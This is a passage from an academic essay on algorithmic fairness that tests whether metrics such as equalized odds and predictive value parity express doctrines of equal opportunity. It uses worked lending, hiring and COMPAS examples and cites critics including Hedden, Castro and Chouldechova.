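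They thought computer scientists had dealt with this by reinterpreting the principle to mean that a contest should judge people on talent and motivation and ignore qualifications that reflect unequal opportunities. If talent and motivation are distributed the same way in every group, all groups should then succeed at the same rate, which is an argument for statistical parity. Khan and colleagues also offered this argument for equalized odds, but equalized odds doesn't require equal success rates, since our bank satisfies it but fails statistical parity.

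A decision made too late to repair someone's childhood can still affect their later life. Khan and colleagues describe a lender that offers an applicant with bad credit a loan at a ruinous interest rate. The borrower defaults, and the next lender sees an even worse record. They also describe an investment bank that gives women smaller portfolios and slower promotions, then holds a fair competition for a senior job, which men tend to win. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering", because the original discrimination now looks like a difference in qualifications.

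Employers can counteract such effects. In one of the 2021 examples, a law firm shortlists every certified paralegal who applies and chooses whom to interview by lottery, because it is willing to train them. The firm would be helping to equalize life chances, but whether society satisfies Rawls's principle would still depend on schools, other employers and much else.

Fishkin's own theory also looks beyond single decisions. It concerns bottlenecks, the decision points people must pass through to reach opportunities, and how those points are arranged. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) apply the theory to algorithms in *Algorithmic Pluralism*. They argue that no set of algorithms should severely limit anyone's access to opportunity.

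If every bank in the country adopted our bank's model, the 12 repayers it wrongly refuses in group A could not borrow anywhere. Each bank's fairness metrics would be the same as if it alone used the model, so they would not show that these people had no other lender. So even the person who proposed the formal-plus view has a theory of equal opportunity that no metric for a single model can express.

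### The case against the 2019 mapping, and a reply

Arif Khan and colleagues object mainly that the 2019 framework by Heidari and colleagues reduces doctrines about whole lives to tests of a single decision. The best reply is that Heidari and colleagues set out to connect fairness metrics with economists' models, as their title says, and did not claim to capture everything in Rawls. They took the condition they call "Rawlsian" from Lefranc and his co-authors. In a footnote, they also acknowledge that Rawls lets talent justify inequality even where people aren't responsible for their talent, and they explain that their single number for effort includes talent. On this reading, "Rawlsian" is the name of a formula. Khan and colleagues partly concede this, suggesting that the choice of economic models over political philosophy might explain the disagreement.

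The critics' main objection is harder to sustain because they also accept the framework's account of Roemer and its application to predictions. Roemer's planner divides a school budget to equalize what people earn as adults. Applying his theory to a model that approves loans narrows it as drastically as the same step narrows Rawls's theory. Perhaps the difference is that Roemer, unlike Rawls, provides a method that a single decision maker can use, which is to rank people within their group.

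The critics assign predictive value parity to formal equality of opportunity. They can consistently accept Roemer's account and reject the derivation of this metric from it, because the proof works only if we give up Roemer's way of ranking people.

But this reply only partly answers the objection, because the economists were studying life chances too. Lefranc and his co-authors compared the adult incomes of people whose fathers had different occupations, so an appeal to economics doesn't explain why the condition should apply to a single loan. Heidari and colleagues also introduce the condition as Rawls's conception and offer the framework as a moral guide for practitioners. The objection doesn't undermine the formula, but the name is misleading, because a practitioner who reads that equalized odds is Rawlsian will probably conclude that Rawls would have approved of it.

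The critics also dispute the absolute view of effort that Heidari and colleagues attribute to Rawls, including the requirement that circumstances must not influence effort. They say that even economists don't interpret Rawls this way, and cite the same article by Lefranc and his co-authors, which does leave out this requirement.

Still, the requirement isn't strange for native talent, which by definition doesn't depend on upbringing. It is less suitable for willingness to use that talent, since a discouraging childhood can weaken that willingness. It also creates a problem for the framework's own derivation of equalized odds, which treats the true label as a measure of what people deserve. If bad schools have made members of group B less able to repay, circumstances have influenced the label, so the label fails the framework's test for Rawlsian effort.

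The remaining objection is about libertarianism, the view that people may do as they like with what they legitimately own. Heidari and colleagues follow the philosopher Richard Arneson in listing it as one of three conceptions of equality of opportunity. Arif Khan and colleagues object that libertarianism treats no advantage as arbitrary and so has nothing to correct. In their 2021 paper, they compare it to a game of Monopoly, in which players may exploit any lucky roll as long as they don't cheat. The objection seems correct, but it doesn't affect the 2019 derivations because none of them uses libertarianism.

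### How the labels have moved

The table lists the doctrine that each work assigns to each metric, with a dash where the work assigns none. The 2026 work is Antonio Ferrara's doctoral thesis, and its assignments come from a co-written paper that the thesis reprints.

| Metric | Heidari and colleagues (2019) | Khan and colleagues (2021) | Arif Khan and colleagues (2022) | *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) |
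|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness to group | Formal | Formal | Formal, but too weak | – |
| Statistical parity | Rawls | Rawls | – | Libertarianism |
| Equalized odds | Rawls | Rawls | Formal-plus | – |
| Equal true positive rates | – | – | Formal-plus | Rawls |
| Accuracy parity | Rawls | Formal | – | – |
| Predictive value parity | Luck egalitarian | – | Formal | – |
| Calibration | – | – | Formal | – |

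Works that assign doctrines to the four main metrics disagree about each one. The reasons differ, and some are more serious than others.

Some changes are mostly about names. In 2021, the three researchers said that a college entrance test that underestimates students who can't afford preparation violates formal equality of opportunity, because it isn't equally accurate for all groups. In 2022, they made nearly the same complaint about the test, but used it to explain why the formal doctrine isn't enough and we need formal-plus.

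The classification of predictive value parity changed from luck egalitarian to formal, but both papers assume that the prediction represents merit and the true label represents what people receive. The 2022 paper makes this explicit for hiring, where a positive label is a job offer. In bank lending, the true label is repayment, and changing the doctrine does not make it any easier to regard repayment as the bank's reward for a good score.

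The paper reprinted in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* misreads the 2019 paper by Heidari and colleagues when it labels statistical parity libertarian. It begins by summarizing the views of Robert Nozick and Milton Friedman as a demand for equal treatment. It then cites Heidari and colleagues, among others, for translating that demand into equal outcomes and hence statistical parity. But Heidari and colleagues derived statistical parity from their Rawlsian condition. They described libertarianism as leaving a company free to use any algorithm it likes, including one that takes race into account.

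The reprinted paper then criticizes the translation because a model could favor a group based on one feature and penalize it based on another, so that the two biases cancel out and approval rates are equal. The paper therefore proposes comparing how much each feature contributes to the predictions for each group. This is a reasonable test of equal treatment, but it is hard to see why a libertarian would require companies to pass it.

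*The Fairness Field Guide* repeats the 2019 proofs and also extends their labels to related metrics without a new moral argument. One example is treatment equality, which requires each group to have the same ratio of false negatives to false positives. The guide calls it Rawlsian because it combines the two error rates in equalized odds, which is Rawlsian according to the 2019 proof. But our bank satisfies equalized odds and fails treatment equality, with 12 false negatives to 8 false positives in group A and 6 to 14 in group B. So even if equalized odds were Rawlsian, it wouldn't follow that treatment equality is too.

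The change in the label for equalized odds reflects a more substantial disagreement about whether a doctrine concerned with life chances can apply to a single decision. If it can't, equalized odds must express a different doctrine. For lending, formal equality of opportunity seems the closest fit, although none of the four works assigns equalized odds to it. Setting D = Y means that everyone who would repay has the same claim to a loan, however they came to be able to repay. The formal principle likewise requires us to judge applicants by the qualifications they have when they apply, while Rawls's principle requires us to ask how they got those qualifications.

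## Whether the metrics follow from the principles

If equalized odds expresses formal equality of opportunity, a decision maker who satisfies one should also satisfy the other. In *Egalitarian Machine Learning* (2023), Castro, O'Brien and Schwan test several such pairings of a metric with a principle. For every pair, they find a case that meets the metric but violates the principle, and another that meets the principle but violates the metric, so the metric is neither sufficient nor necessary for the principle.

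Castro and his co-authors praise the 2019 framework as a rare attempt to connect metrics with egalitarian principles, and say their own work builds on it. They hold that basic moral principles and the facts of a situation together determine which egalitarian principle applies, such as formal equality of opportunity. A metric is appropriate in that situation if its results come close enough to what the egalitarian principle requires. People who disagree about basic morality can therefore still agree on a metric.

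### A hiring test and a graduate school

Suppose an employer gives applicants a free aptitude test that is accurate but not perfect. Members of a disadvantaged minority are more likely to be qualified, because other employers discriminate against them and so leave many good candidates looking for work. The results are:

| | Minority: passed | Minority: failed | Majority: passed | Majority: failed |
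|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 180 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| Not qualified | 20 | 90 | 5 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

In both groups, 90% of those who pass are qualified and 90% of those who fail are not, so the test satisfies predictive value parity. But 95% of qualified minority applicants pass, compared with 82% of qualified majority applicants. Among unqualified applicants, 18% of the minority group pass, compared with 5% of the majority group. The test therefore fails both conditions of equalized odds.

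Castro and his co-authors think the employer still satisfies formal equality of opportunity, because it considers everyone and judges them on their merits as well as the test allows. The pass rates differ because the test is imperfect and the groups have different base rates, not because the employer favors anyone. If they are right, equalized odds isn't necessary for formal equality.

The example is a problem for the 2019 derivation because both of the derivation's assumptions seem true here. A job offer is good for whoever gets it, and the qualified applicants are the ones who deserve it. Someone who accepts the derivation must therefore say that the employer is unfair to qualified majority applicants, since the test misses them more than three times as often as qualified minority applicants.

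Castro and his co-authors disagree, partly because the test reduces an existing inequality and benefits the worse-off group. But these may only be reasons to accept some unfairness. Suppose we swap the groups, so that the test misses 18% of qualified minority applicants and 5% of qualified majority ones. The employer would still be judging everyone on merit, but the test would now add to the minority's disadvantage. Castro and his co-authors also consider COMPAS unfair for sacrificing equal error rates in pursuit of calibration. So formal equality can't be their only reason for approving of the hiring test.

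Their graduate school example shows that equalized odds isn't sufficient either. The school's admissions system has to satisfy the metric, but members of a minority that values education highly are more likely to be qualified. To keep the error rates equal, the system rejects some minority applicants who are probably qualified.

This could happen in the hiring example. An employer who knows only who passed could equalize the odds by randomly turning away about 23 of the 200 minority applicants who passed and accepting about 11 of the 100 majority applicants who failed. It would then accept 84% of qualified applicants and 16% of unqualified ones in each group. But about 21 of the 23 people it turned away would be qualified, as would only about one of the 11 it accepted despite failing.

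Each of those 23 people would have kept the job if they had belonged to the majority, so the employer violates formal equality. Yet the employer satisfies equalized odds and, under the 2019 assumptions, the Rawlsian condition. Formal equality requires selectors to treat each application properly, which equal group rates can't guarantee.

Blindness to group membership does not match formal equality any better. A system that is not given applicants' race can still infer it from other data and penalize them for it. Conversely, an employer who knows that a test underestimates a minority's ability may have to consider group membership to judge members of that minority on merit.

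### Counterfactual fairness

The remaining pairs involve counterfactual fairness, which the 2019 framework doesn't cover. A prediction is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one had they belonged to a different group. Let Ŷ(z) be the prediction someone would have received as a member of group z, including any effects of group membership on their schooling, income and so on. The metric requires that

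Ŷ(z) = Ŷ(z′) for every person and all groups z and z′.

A confusion table records only what actually happened, so it can't show whether this holds. An auditor also needs a causal model, like the one Castro used in the law school example. The metric also doesn't fit the 2019 template, which compares different people in the actual world rather than the same person in two possible worlds.

Decisions can be counterfactually fair without meeting substantive equality of opportunity, though the two seem a natural match. The substantive principle adds to the formal one a requirement that everyone must have had sufficient opportunity to become qualified. Suppose a law school's applicants come from two colleges with the same racial mix, only one of which offered a pre-law course. If the law school selects applicants who passed the course, race makes no difference to the result, so the decisions are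 counterfactually fair even though students at the other college had no chance to take the course.

In the opposite case, an internship requires fluent Spanish. All the applicants had to take a language class at school and could have chosen Spanish, but many Hispanic applicants speak it at home. Some of these Hispanic applicants would have failed the employer's Spanish exam if they had not been Hispanic, so using the exam violates counterfactual fairness. Castro and his co-authors see no violation of substantive equality, because everyone had the opportunity to learn the language.

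This second example works only on a fairly weak reading of Rawls's principle. A Hispanic applicant with little interest in languages may be fluent while an equally uninterested applicant from another background is not. On the strong reading, this advantage is unfair, so the exam violates both Rawls's principle and counterfactual fairness.

We can match the metric with luck egalitarianism by extending it from race and gender to every trait that people aren't responsible for. Castro and his co-authors test this match with the example of Frank and Rita, who inherited neighboring businesses and have applied for loan insurance. The bank's model predicts the quality of each applicant's future business decisions. Frank is usually reckless but won't make another bad decision soon, while Rita is usually careful but will soon make one. The model predicts this correctly, so the bank insures Frank and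 refuses Rita. A meteorite then hits Frank's business, Rita's mistake ruins hers, and both default.

The bank's decision is counterfactually fair because it depends only on choices for which Frank and Rita are responsible. But most luck egalitarians would consider their whole record of choices. Rita's is better, so they would find it unfair that she ends up worse off. In a second version, the model predicts local disasters, so the bank refuses Frank and insures Rita. This violates counterfactual fairness because nobody is responsible for a meteorite, but luck egalitarians have no objection because the outcome matches Frank's and Rita's overall records.

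Castro and his co-authors admit that these examples are unusual. A bank that had known both customers for years could have judged them on their whole records. The cases reveal a choice that the 2019 framework also leaves open, which is whether its single number for effort summarizes one decision or a lifetime of them.

Metrics may still be useful for applying moral principles, and Castro and his co-authors expect each of the metrics they discuss to be appropriate in some contexts. Their examples refute the claim that a metric and a principle always agree, but Heidari and colleagues never made that claim. The hiring and graduate school cases are a bigger problem for the framework, because the assumptions it uses to derive equalized odds seem to hold in both.

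### Coins, rooms and class sections

Most of the metrics may not be necessary for fairness under any principle. Hedden (2021) argues this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* with an example about coins. Each person receives a random coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, then goes to room A or room B at random. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

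In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have a 60% chance and 10 have a 40% chance. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, which gives 10 heads in each room of 20. The base rates are equal, but the algorithm violates all four of the main metrics:

| Quantity | Room A | Room B | Metric violated |
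|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% | Statistical parity |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% | Equalized odds |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% | Equalized odds |
| Error rate | 20% | 40% | Accuracy parity |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% | Predictive value parity |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% | Predictive value parity |

Hedden finds nothing unfair here. The algorithm uses the one relevant fact about each person and ignores which room they are in, and no other method could be expected to predict better. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 50%. A necessary condition for fairness must hold in every fair case, so one fair algorithm that violates a metric shows that the metric isn't necessary. Of the 11 statistical criteria Hedden considers, only calibration within groups isn't ruled out this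 way, since a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room.

Hedden argues that the algorithm would be fair even if something depended on its predictions, since people could win or lose money according to them without the algorithm treating anyone unfairly because of their room.

This reply creates a problem for the 2019 framework. Suppose everyone predicted to get heads wins a prize, and under the rules of the game, the people who actually get heads deserve it. Then A = Ŷ and D = Y. The room a person enters is morally arbitrary, so the Rawlsian condition requires equal error rates in the two rooms, and the best possible predictor fails it. The framework could avoid the conclusion that this predictor is unfair only by excluding rooms from the circumstances that count. But the economic models define a circumstance as any factor that people aren't accountable for.

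Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence that an algorithm uses race or a proxy for it, and that a fair prediction can lead to an unjust decision. He also points out that whether violating a metric harms a group depends on the predictions' consequences. This is compatible with the 2019 framework's conditional claim that a metric matters only when certain assumptions about benefits and desert are true.

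The philosopher Robert Long reaches a similar conclusion about one metric in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021), which argues that equal false positive rates are morally irrelevant. Long's example concerns grades in different sections of a course. Suppose that two sections have 60 students each. In the first, 40 papers look strong and 20 look weak. In the second, 20 look strong and 40 look weak. The teacher gives an A to every paper that looks strong and a B to the rest, and a quarter of the As and a quarter of the Bs are wrong.

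In the first section, 25 papers deserve a B and 10 of them get an A, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second, 35 papers deserve a B and 5 of them get an A, so the rate is 14%. Yet a student who wrote a B paper has no reason to prefer either section, because the teacher would give the same paper the same grade in both. Long also denies that equal false positive rates are a form of equality of opportunity.

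The argument is convincing for class sections, because a student can change sections without changing the paper. It is harder to apply to race. If a Black defendant had been white, the police might have arrested them less often, and their risk score might have been lower. The defendant could therefore have reason to prefer the other group's position, even if the algorithm treats identical records identically. Counterfactual fairness is meant to detect this kind of difference.

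### Do the groups have to matter?

Loi and colleagues reply that Hedden and Long both use groups that aren't socially salient, so their examples leave open the possibility that unequal error rates are unfair between races, even if they are fair between rooms. Loi and colleagues adapted Long's grading example by making the students Buddhists and Muslims. Their reply relies on the intuition that unequal error rates are more troubling between religions than between sections.

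The reply shows that fair equality of chances is consistent with the coin example, but it doesn't show that the principle is true. Hedden already acknowledges that rooms, unlike races, aren't the basis of historical oppression and don't influence how people behave. He could say that these differences explain why society is unjust but don't make an accurate predictor unfair. Loi and colleagues would still need to explain why social salience makes an otherwise harmless statistical difference unfair.

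Fabian Beigang's *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023) gives an example with salient groups, in which a model has a higher false positive rate for one ethnic group only because it is biased against young people and a larger share of that group is young. Suppose the rate is 30% for young people and 10% for older people, whatever their ethnicity. If 60% of one group and 20% of the other are young, the groups' false positive rates are 22% and 14%. Beigang considers the model fair with respect to ethnicity because people of the same age have the same chance of an error.

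Loi and colleagues disagree. They think the model is unfair to the ethnic group even though the cause is age, as long as the link between age and ethnicity is a lasting feature of the society and not a coincidence.

Both positions are coherent because they answer different questions. If we want to know whether ethnicity causes the errors, we should compare people of the same age. If we want to know whether equally deserving members of each group fare equally well, we should hold age fixed only if it justifies a difference in treatment, and here it doesn't. In any case, the example is a weak argument against equalized odds, since everyone agrees that the model is biased against young people, and removing that bias would also remove the gap between the ethnic groups.

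*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) objects to a different feature of Hedden's example. The coin algorithm uses information about each person's own coin, whereas most real systems judge people by data about others who resemble them. The paper argues that this difference is morally important, so group metrics could be necessary for predictions based on other people's data even if they aren't for predictions like the coin algorithm's.

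Hedden partly answers this with another example, a perfectly calibrated algorithm that predicts something like loan default from any features we choose. If we randomly divided the people it scores between two rooms, it could violate the same metrics without being unfair to anyone because of their room. Judging people by data about others therefore doesn't make equal error rates necessary for every pair of groups. Viganò and her co-authors could still defend the metrics for groups such as races, but they would also need to explain why those groups are special.

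Calibration may not be necessary either. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we don't require it in ordinary hiring, so it is unclear why algorithms should have to meet a higher standard. Hedden describes a case in which calibration conflicts with another attractive condition, blindness to groups. If the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has a 30% chance, a calibrated algorithm has to treat people differently according to their room. Hedden would give up blindness to groups rather than calibration if he had to choose.

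### Choosing the variables to fit the metric

A metric that isn't always necessary for fairness might still express equality of opportunity under the right assumptions. But that connection could come entirely from the assumptions. The 2019 framework sets A and D separately for each metric, and with enough freedom in setting them, we can also derive metrics that nobody could defend as expressing equality of opportunity.

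Treatment equality requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in each group. Suppose D is 1 for everyone the bank's model misjudges and 0 for everyone else, and A is 1 for people who would repay but don't get a loan and 0 for everyone else. If A is independent of group given D, refused repayers make up the same share of misjudged applicants in each group, which is equivalent to treatment equality.

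The algebra is correct, but the moral assumptions are absurd because they imply that a wrongful refusal is a benefit and that people deserve the same because the model made a mistake about them. The framework's Rawlsian condition would rule out this D because D depends on the model, but the condition used for predictive value parity allows it. That published derivation also treats a wrongful refusal as an undeserved gain.

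Castro, O'Brien and Schwan point out that if we can choose the variables freely for each case, we can always force a "gerrymandered" match between a formula and a principle, though they don't direct this at the 2019 framework. To avoid the problem in their own tests, they assume that people use each metric in good faith and choose the variables by a fixed rule that comes from the principle and applies across many cases.

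Heidari and colleagues could accept this restriction. They don't claim that all their assumptions are true of the same bank at the same time. They aim to show what someone who chooses a metric would have to believe, and those beliefs can be false. Loi and colleagues similarly hope that their principle will help people argue against a metric as well as for it.

Suppose an auditor decides, before looking at any metric, that a loan is equally good for everyone and that people deserve one if they would repay on fair terms. Then the framework doesn't require statistical parity, because not everyone deserves a loan. It doesn't require accuracy parity either, because being wrongly refused is worse for an applicant than being wrongly approved. If the bank offers group B unfair terms, the framework also doesn't require equalized odds on the recorded labels, because some recorded defaulters deserve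 loans. The auditor's assumptions could easily rule out all the standard metrics, so the framework is not trivial when someone chooses the assumptions before looking at the metrics.

If the auditor instead starts with a favorite metric and looks for values of A and D that produce it, the derivation gives no independent reason to use that metric. Some papers come close to this. Loi and colleagues chose the moral theory in their racing example because it leads to predictive value parity. The crime experiment in the 2019 paper based desert on actual safety for one group of communities and predicted safety for the other, which no fixed rule would allow.

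Even when the auditor chooses the variables first, most of the moral content comes from those choices. Equality of opportunity, as the framework represents it, adds only the requirement that group membership make no difference among equally deserving people. That requirement is substantial, but a bank can't use it to determine which applicants are equally deserving or what counts as a benefit.

### When a metric becomes a target

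A metric that is justified as a measure can still be a poor target. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) that fairness metrics are particularly vulnerable to this problem. They illustrate it with the method Hardt and colleagues proposed for adjusting an existing model's predictions.

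The method gives each group its own cutoff for a positive prediction. If that isn't enough, it randomizes some of the decisions near the cutoff. These adjustments have moral implications, because a cutoff represents a view about how bad each kind of mistake is. For a calibrated score, if correct decisions cost nothing, the best cutoff is

t = c(FP) / (c(FP) + c(FN)),

where c(FP) and c(FN) are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. The German bank described earlier loses ten times as much from a default as it earns from a repaid loan, so its cutoff is 10/11, or about 91%. Lowering the cutoff to 80% for one group would treat a default in that group as only four times as bad as a missed repayer. This might be a reasonable way to help a disadvantaged group, but a method that chooses cutoffs automatically doesn't check whether anyone has a moral reason for the difference.

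Randomization can also make people worse off without helping anyone. Suppose a medical model detects a deadly disease in 90% of the sick patients in one group but only 70% in another, because the available health indicators are less informative about the second group. Both groups have a false positive rate of 10%. Changing the cutoff can't make the indicators more informative. To equalize the odds at the second group's rates, the hospital would have to randomize some of its decisions about the first group. It would then miss 20 more of every 100 sick patients in that group, and no patient in the second group would benefit.

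The same adjustment is easier to justify when people compete for a limited number of places. If an employer can interview only ten people, wrongly rejecting someone from an advantaged group frees a place for someone else. Weerts and colleagues think that past injustice might give members of a disadvantaged group a claim to that place, but they see no similar argument for withholding treatment from sick patients.

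Statistical parity can also equalize treatment rates without equalizing benefits. Suppose two groups are equally likely to have a disease and need treatment, but the disease often causes no symptoms in one group, so doctors miss more cases there. The hospital can't tell which people in that group are the missed cases. If it treats more of them to equalize treatment rates, it will expose many healthy people to severe side effects.

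Weerts and colleagues also describe a case in which adjusting the cutoff works well. Biased managers have lowered the performance scores of everyone in one group by about the same amount, and an employer uses these scores to train a model that selects people for interviews. If the employer lowers that group's cutoff by that amount, equally able people face the same standard. Like Fishkin's bonus points, the adjustment uses group membership only to correct an error in measurement.

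Narayanan (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. The interview example suggests that the relationship can be close. But the employer needs to know how much the managers' bias lowered the scores, and none of the metrics can measure that.

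## Whether the framework settles the conflict between metrics

An imperfect model can't satisfy both equalized odds and predictive value parity when base rates differ. Heidari and colleagues use their framework to argue that failing to satisfy both is often no moral loss, because usually at most one of the two metrics is appropriate in a given context.

### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the conflict to an identity that holds in any confusion table. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates. If a lender has N applicants from the group, pN of them would repay, and it approves TPR × pN of those. For every repayer it approves, it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV defaulters. Dividing the number of approved defaulters by the total number of defaulters, (1 − p)N,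 gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only p/(1 − p) can still differ, so if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ. The one exception is a lender that approves no defaulters, or no repayers, in either group.

If our bank still approved 24 of group B's repayers, it could raise group B's PPV to group A's 0.857 only by approving 4 of group B's defaulters instead of 14. Group B's false positive rate would then fall from 20% to 5.7%, while group A's stayed at 20%.

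The bank could instead equalize PPV and the false positive rate and let the true positive rates differ. But repayers in group B would then be 3.5 times as likely to get a loan as repayers in group A. If the bank still approved 80% of group B's repayers, it could approve only 23% of group A's.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for graded scores. They consider three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people with a positive label have the same average score in each group, and so do people with a negative label. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

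*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) gives a short proof based on average scores. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If s₁ is the average score of the group's repayers and s₀ that of its defaulters, then

p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀ = p, so s₀ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − s₁).

If repayers' scores average 0.8 in both groups, defaulters' scores must average 0.3 in group A but 0.09 in group B. With unequal base rates, both averages can match across the groups only if repayers average 1 and defaulters average 0, which is perfect prediction.

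Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their results apply to any method of producing scores, so replacing the algorithm with a human judge would not avoid the conflict.

### Two moral readings

Heidari and colleagues interpret these results as contradictions between moral assumptions, since equalized odds bases desert on the true label and predictive value parity bases it on the prediction. If people who would repay deserve loans, for example, the bank should satisfy equalized odds, and it can fail predictive value parity without violating equality of opportunity.

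The contradiction between the assumptions doesn't explain the mathematical conflict between the metrics, though. The assumptions contradict each other whenever the model makes a mistake, but the metrics conflict only if base rates also differ. If group B had the same confusion table as group A, the model would satisfy both metrics, but the two assumptions would still imply different things about what 20 of every 100 applicants deserve. The reading is defensible only in its advice to give up a metric without regret if its moral assumption is false.

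Arif Khan and colleagues connect the conflict with people's earlier lives. In their scheme, predictive value parity serves the backward-facing aim of rewarding past qualifications, and equal error rates serve the forward-facing aim of estimating future success accurately. They treat base rates as a rough proxy for life chances, and conclude that no contest can achieve both aims when life chances are unequal. They propose improving people's opportunities over a lifetime, which choosing between the two metrics cannot do.

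They are right that equal base rates would remove the conflict. But base rates are an unreliable guide to life chances, since group B might have a lower repayment rate because its members prefer risky ventures. Unequal life chances are also not enough to produce the conflict. A perfect model would satisfy both metrics at our bank even if the whole difference in repayment came from unjust schooling. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* (Erman, Furendal and Möller) points out that the conflict depends on both imperfect prediction and unequal base rates.

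### What the readings imply about COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives results for defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica counted medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, so a positive prediction is bad for the defendant.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
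|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 71% |

ProPublica's complaint concerned the second and third rows. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, pointed to the similar positive predictive values.

The difference in base rates makes some gap in error rates unavoidable if the predictive values are equal, but it doesn't explain the whole gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. With the same PPV and true positive rate as Black defendants, white defendants would have had a false positive rate of about 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. Their actual rate was 23%, partly because COMPAS flagged a smaller share of white reoffenders.

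However, Chouldechova calculated that equalizing both the false positive rates and the PPVs would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%.

On the 2019 reading, we should ask what defendants deserve. If being rated low risk is the benefit, and everyone who won't reoffend deserves it, then equal error rates are the right test and ProPublica's complaint is sound. To support predictive value parity, we would have to say that the score determines what defendants deserve and that their later record is the benefit. This is hard to believe, since a clean record doesn't compensate someone a court wrongly detained.

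But a defender of COMPAS could reject both sets of assumptions. Nobody has committed the predicted crime yet, so a court might hold that only a defendant's actual risk can justify detention. The framework would then require equally risky defendants to have the same chance of a low-risk rating, whatever their race. This requirement differs from both disputed metrics. A court that knew everyone's exact risk and applied one cutoff would meet it, but its false positive rates could still differ between races.

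All these assumptions also depend on the data. Chouldechova notes that "reoffending" here means arrest for a new crime, and that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the year she cites, so unequal policing could distort the comparison of error rates.

ProPublica's dataset also contains too many reoffenders because of a processing mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects it, which lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake affects the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so it matters more for Northpointe's defense than for ProPublica's complaint.

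Arif Khan and colleagues use their scheme to clarify the dispute, but they believe courts should not use an algorithm like COMPAS at all. They also treat the score as a way of allocating help such as counseling. That would reverse who has the complaint, because if a high score brought help instead of detention, the people who lost out would include the 48% of white reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk.

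### When both complaints are legitimate

The 2019 reading is most convincing when only one comparison between people matters. Loi and colleagues, who defend fair equality of chances, claim more cautiously that moral analysis can dissolve the conflict "in some cases".

Lending is harder because a bank affects people both when it approves them and when their repayments fall due. This alone doesn't bring back the conflict between metrics, because the case for equalized odds still holds when a loan is worth different amounts to people who repay and people who default.

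The conflict returns when we also compare borrowers with each other. Repayers in one group may complain that they are less likely to get a loan than repayers in the other, while borrowers in group B may complain that they are more likely to default. These complaints are compatible because the first is about access to credit and the second is about how safe that credit is.

These two complaints alone are compatible, since groups with different base rates can have the same true positive rate and the same PPV. Our bank could achieve this by approving only 4 of group B's defaulters, if it had good enough information to identify the other 10. It could also make worse decisions about group A, approving 28 of that group's defaulters instead of 8, but this would help no one who would repay. The two metrics become incompatible only when we also require defaulters in each group to have the same chance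 of a mistaken loan.

The framework helps by directing attention to whether defaulters have any such claim. Someone who denies that they do can drop the requirement of equal false positive rates and keep the other two conditions. But if all three claims are sound, the framework offers no way to decide which one to leave unmet.

Combining the two views of desert doesn't settle the conflict either. Suppose people are equally deserving only if they have the same true label and the same prediction. We then compare only people in the same cell of the confusion table. If the value of each outcome doesn't depend on group, they all receive the same benefit, so every model passes the test.

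Calibration can also matter for reasons unrelated to desert. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if a score of 0.7 means different things for two races, a decision maker has an incentive to treat people with that score differently according to race. A judge could therefore want calibrated scores as reliable evidence while also believing that everyone who won't reoffend deserves equal treatment. This judge would lose reliable evidence by giving up calibration, even though only one of the framework's moral assumptions is true.

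*Predictive fairness* (Herlitz 2022) proposes three principles for people who think both metrics matter. First, a method is better overall if it is better on one dimension of fairness and worse on none. Second, decision makers should tell the affected community about any unintended differences in impact. Third, a method that is relatively better for a worse-off group is preferable to one that is relatively better for a better-off group. The third principle could favor reducing false positives for Black defendants, but it rests on concern for the worse off rather than on equality of opportunity.

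### Changing what the criteria compare

Fabian Beigang tries to remove the conflict by revising both metrics. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023) and Beigang's doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), use matching, a method from causal inference that compares members of different groups who are alike in relevant respects.

Suppose the model that satisfied predictive value parity earlier approves exactly the applicants with a steady income, 60 in group A and 20 in group B. In both groups, 90% of people with a steady income would repay, and 15% of the rest would. The model fails equalized odds because it approves 90% of group A's repayers but only 60% of group B's.

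Now match all 20 of group B's members who have a steady income with 20 such people in group A, and all 40 of group A's members who don't with 40 such people in group B. This leaves 60 people in each group:

| Among the matched applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
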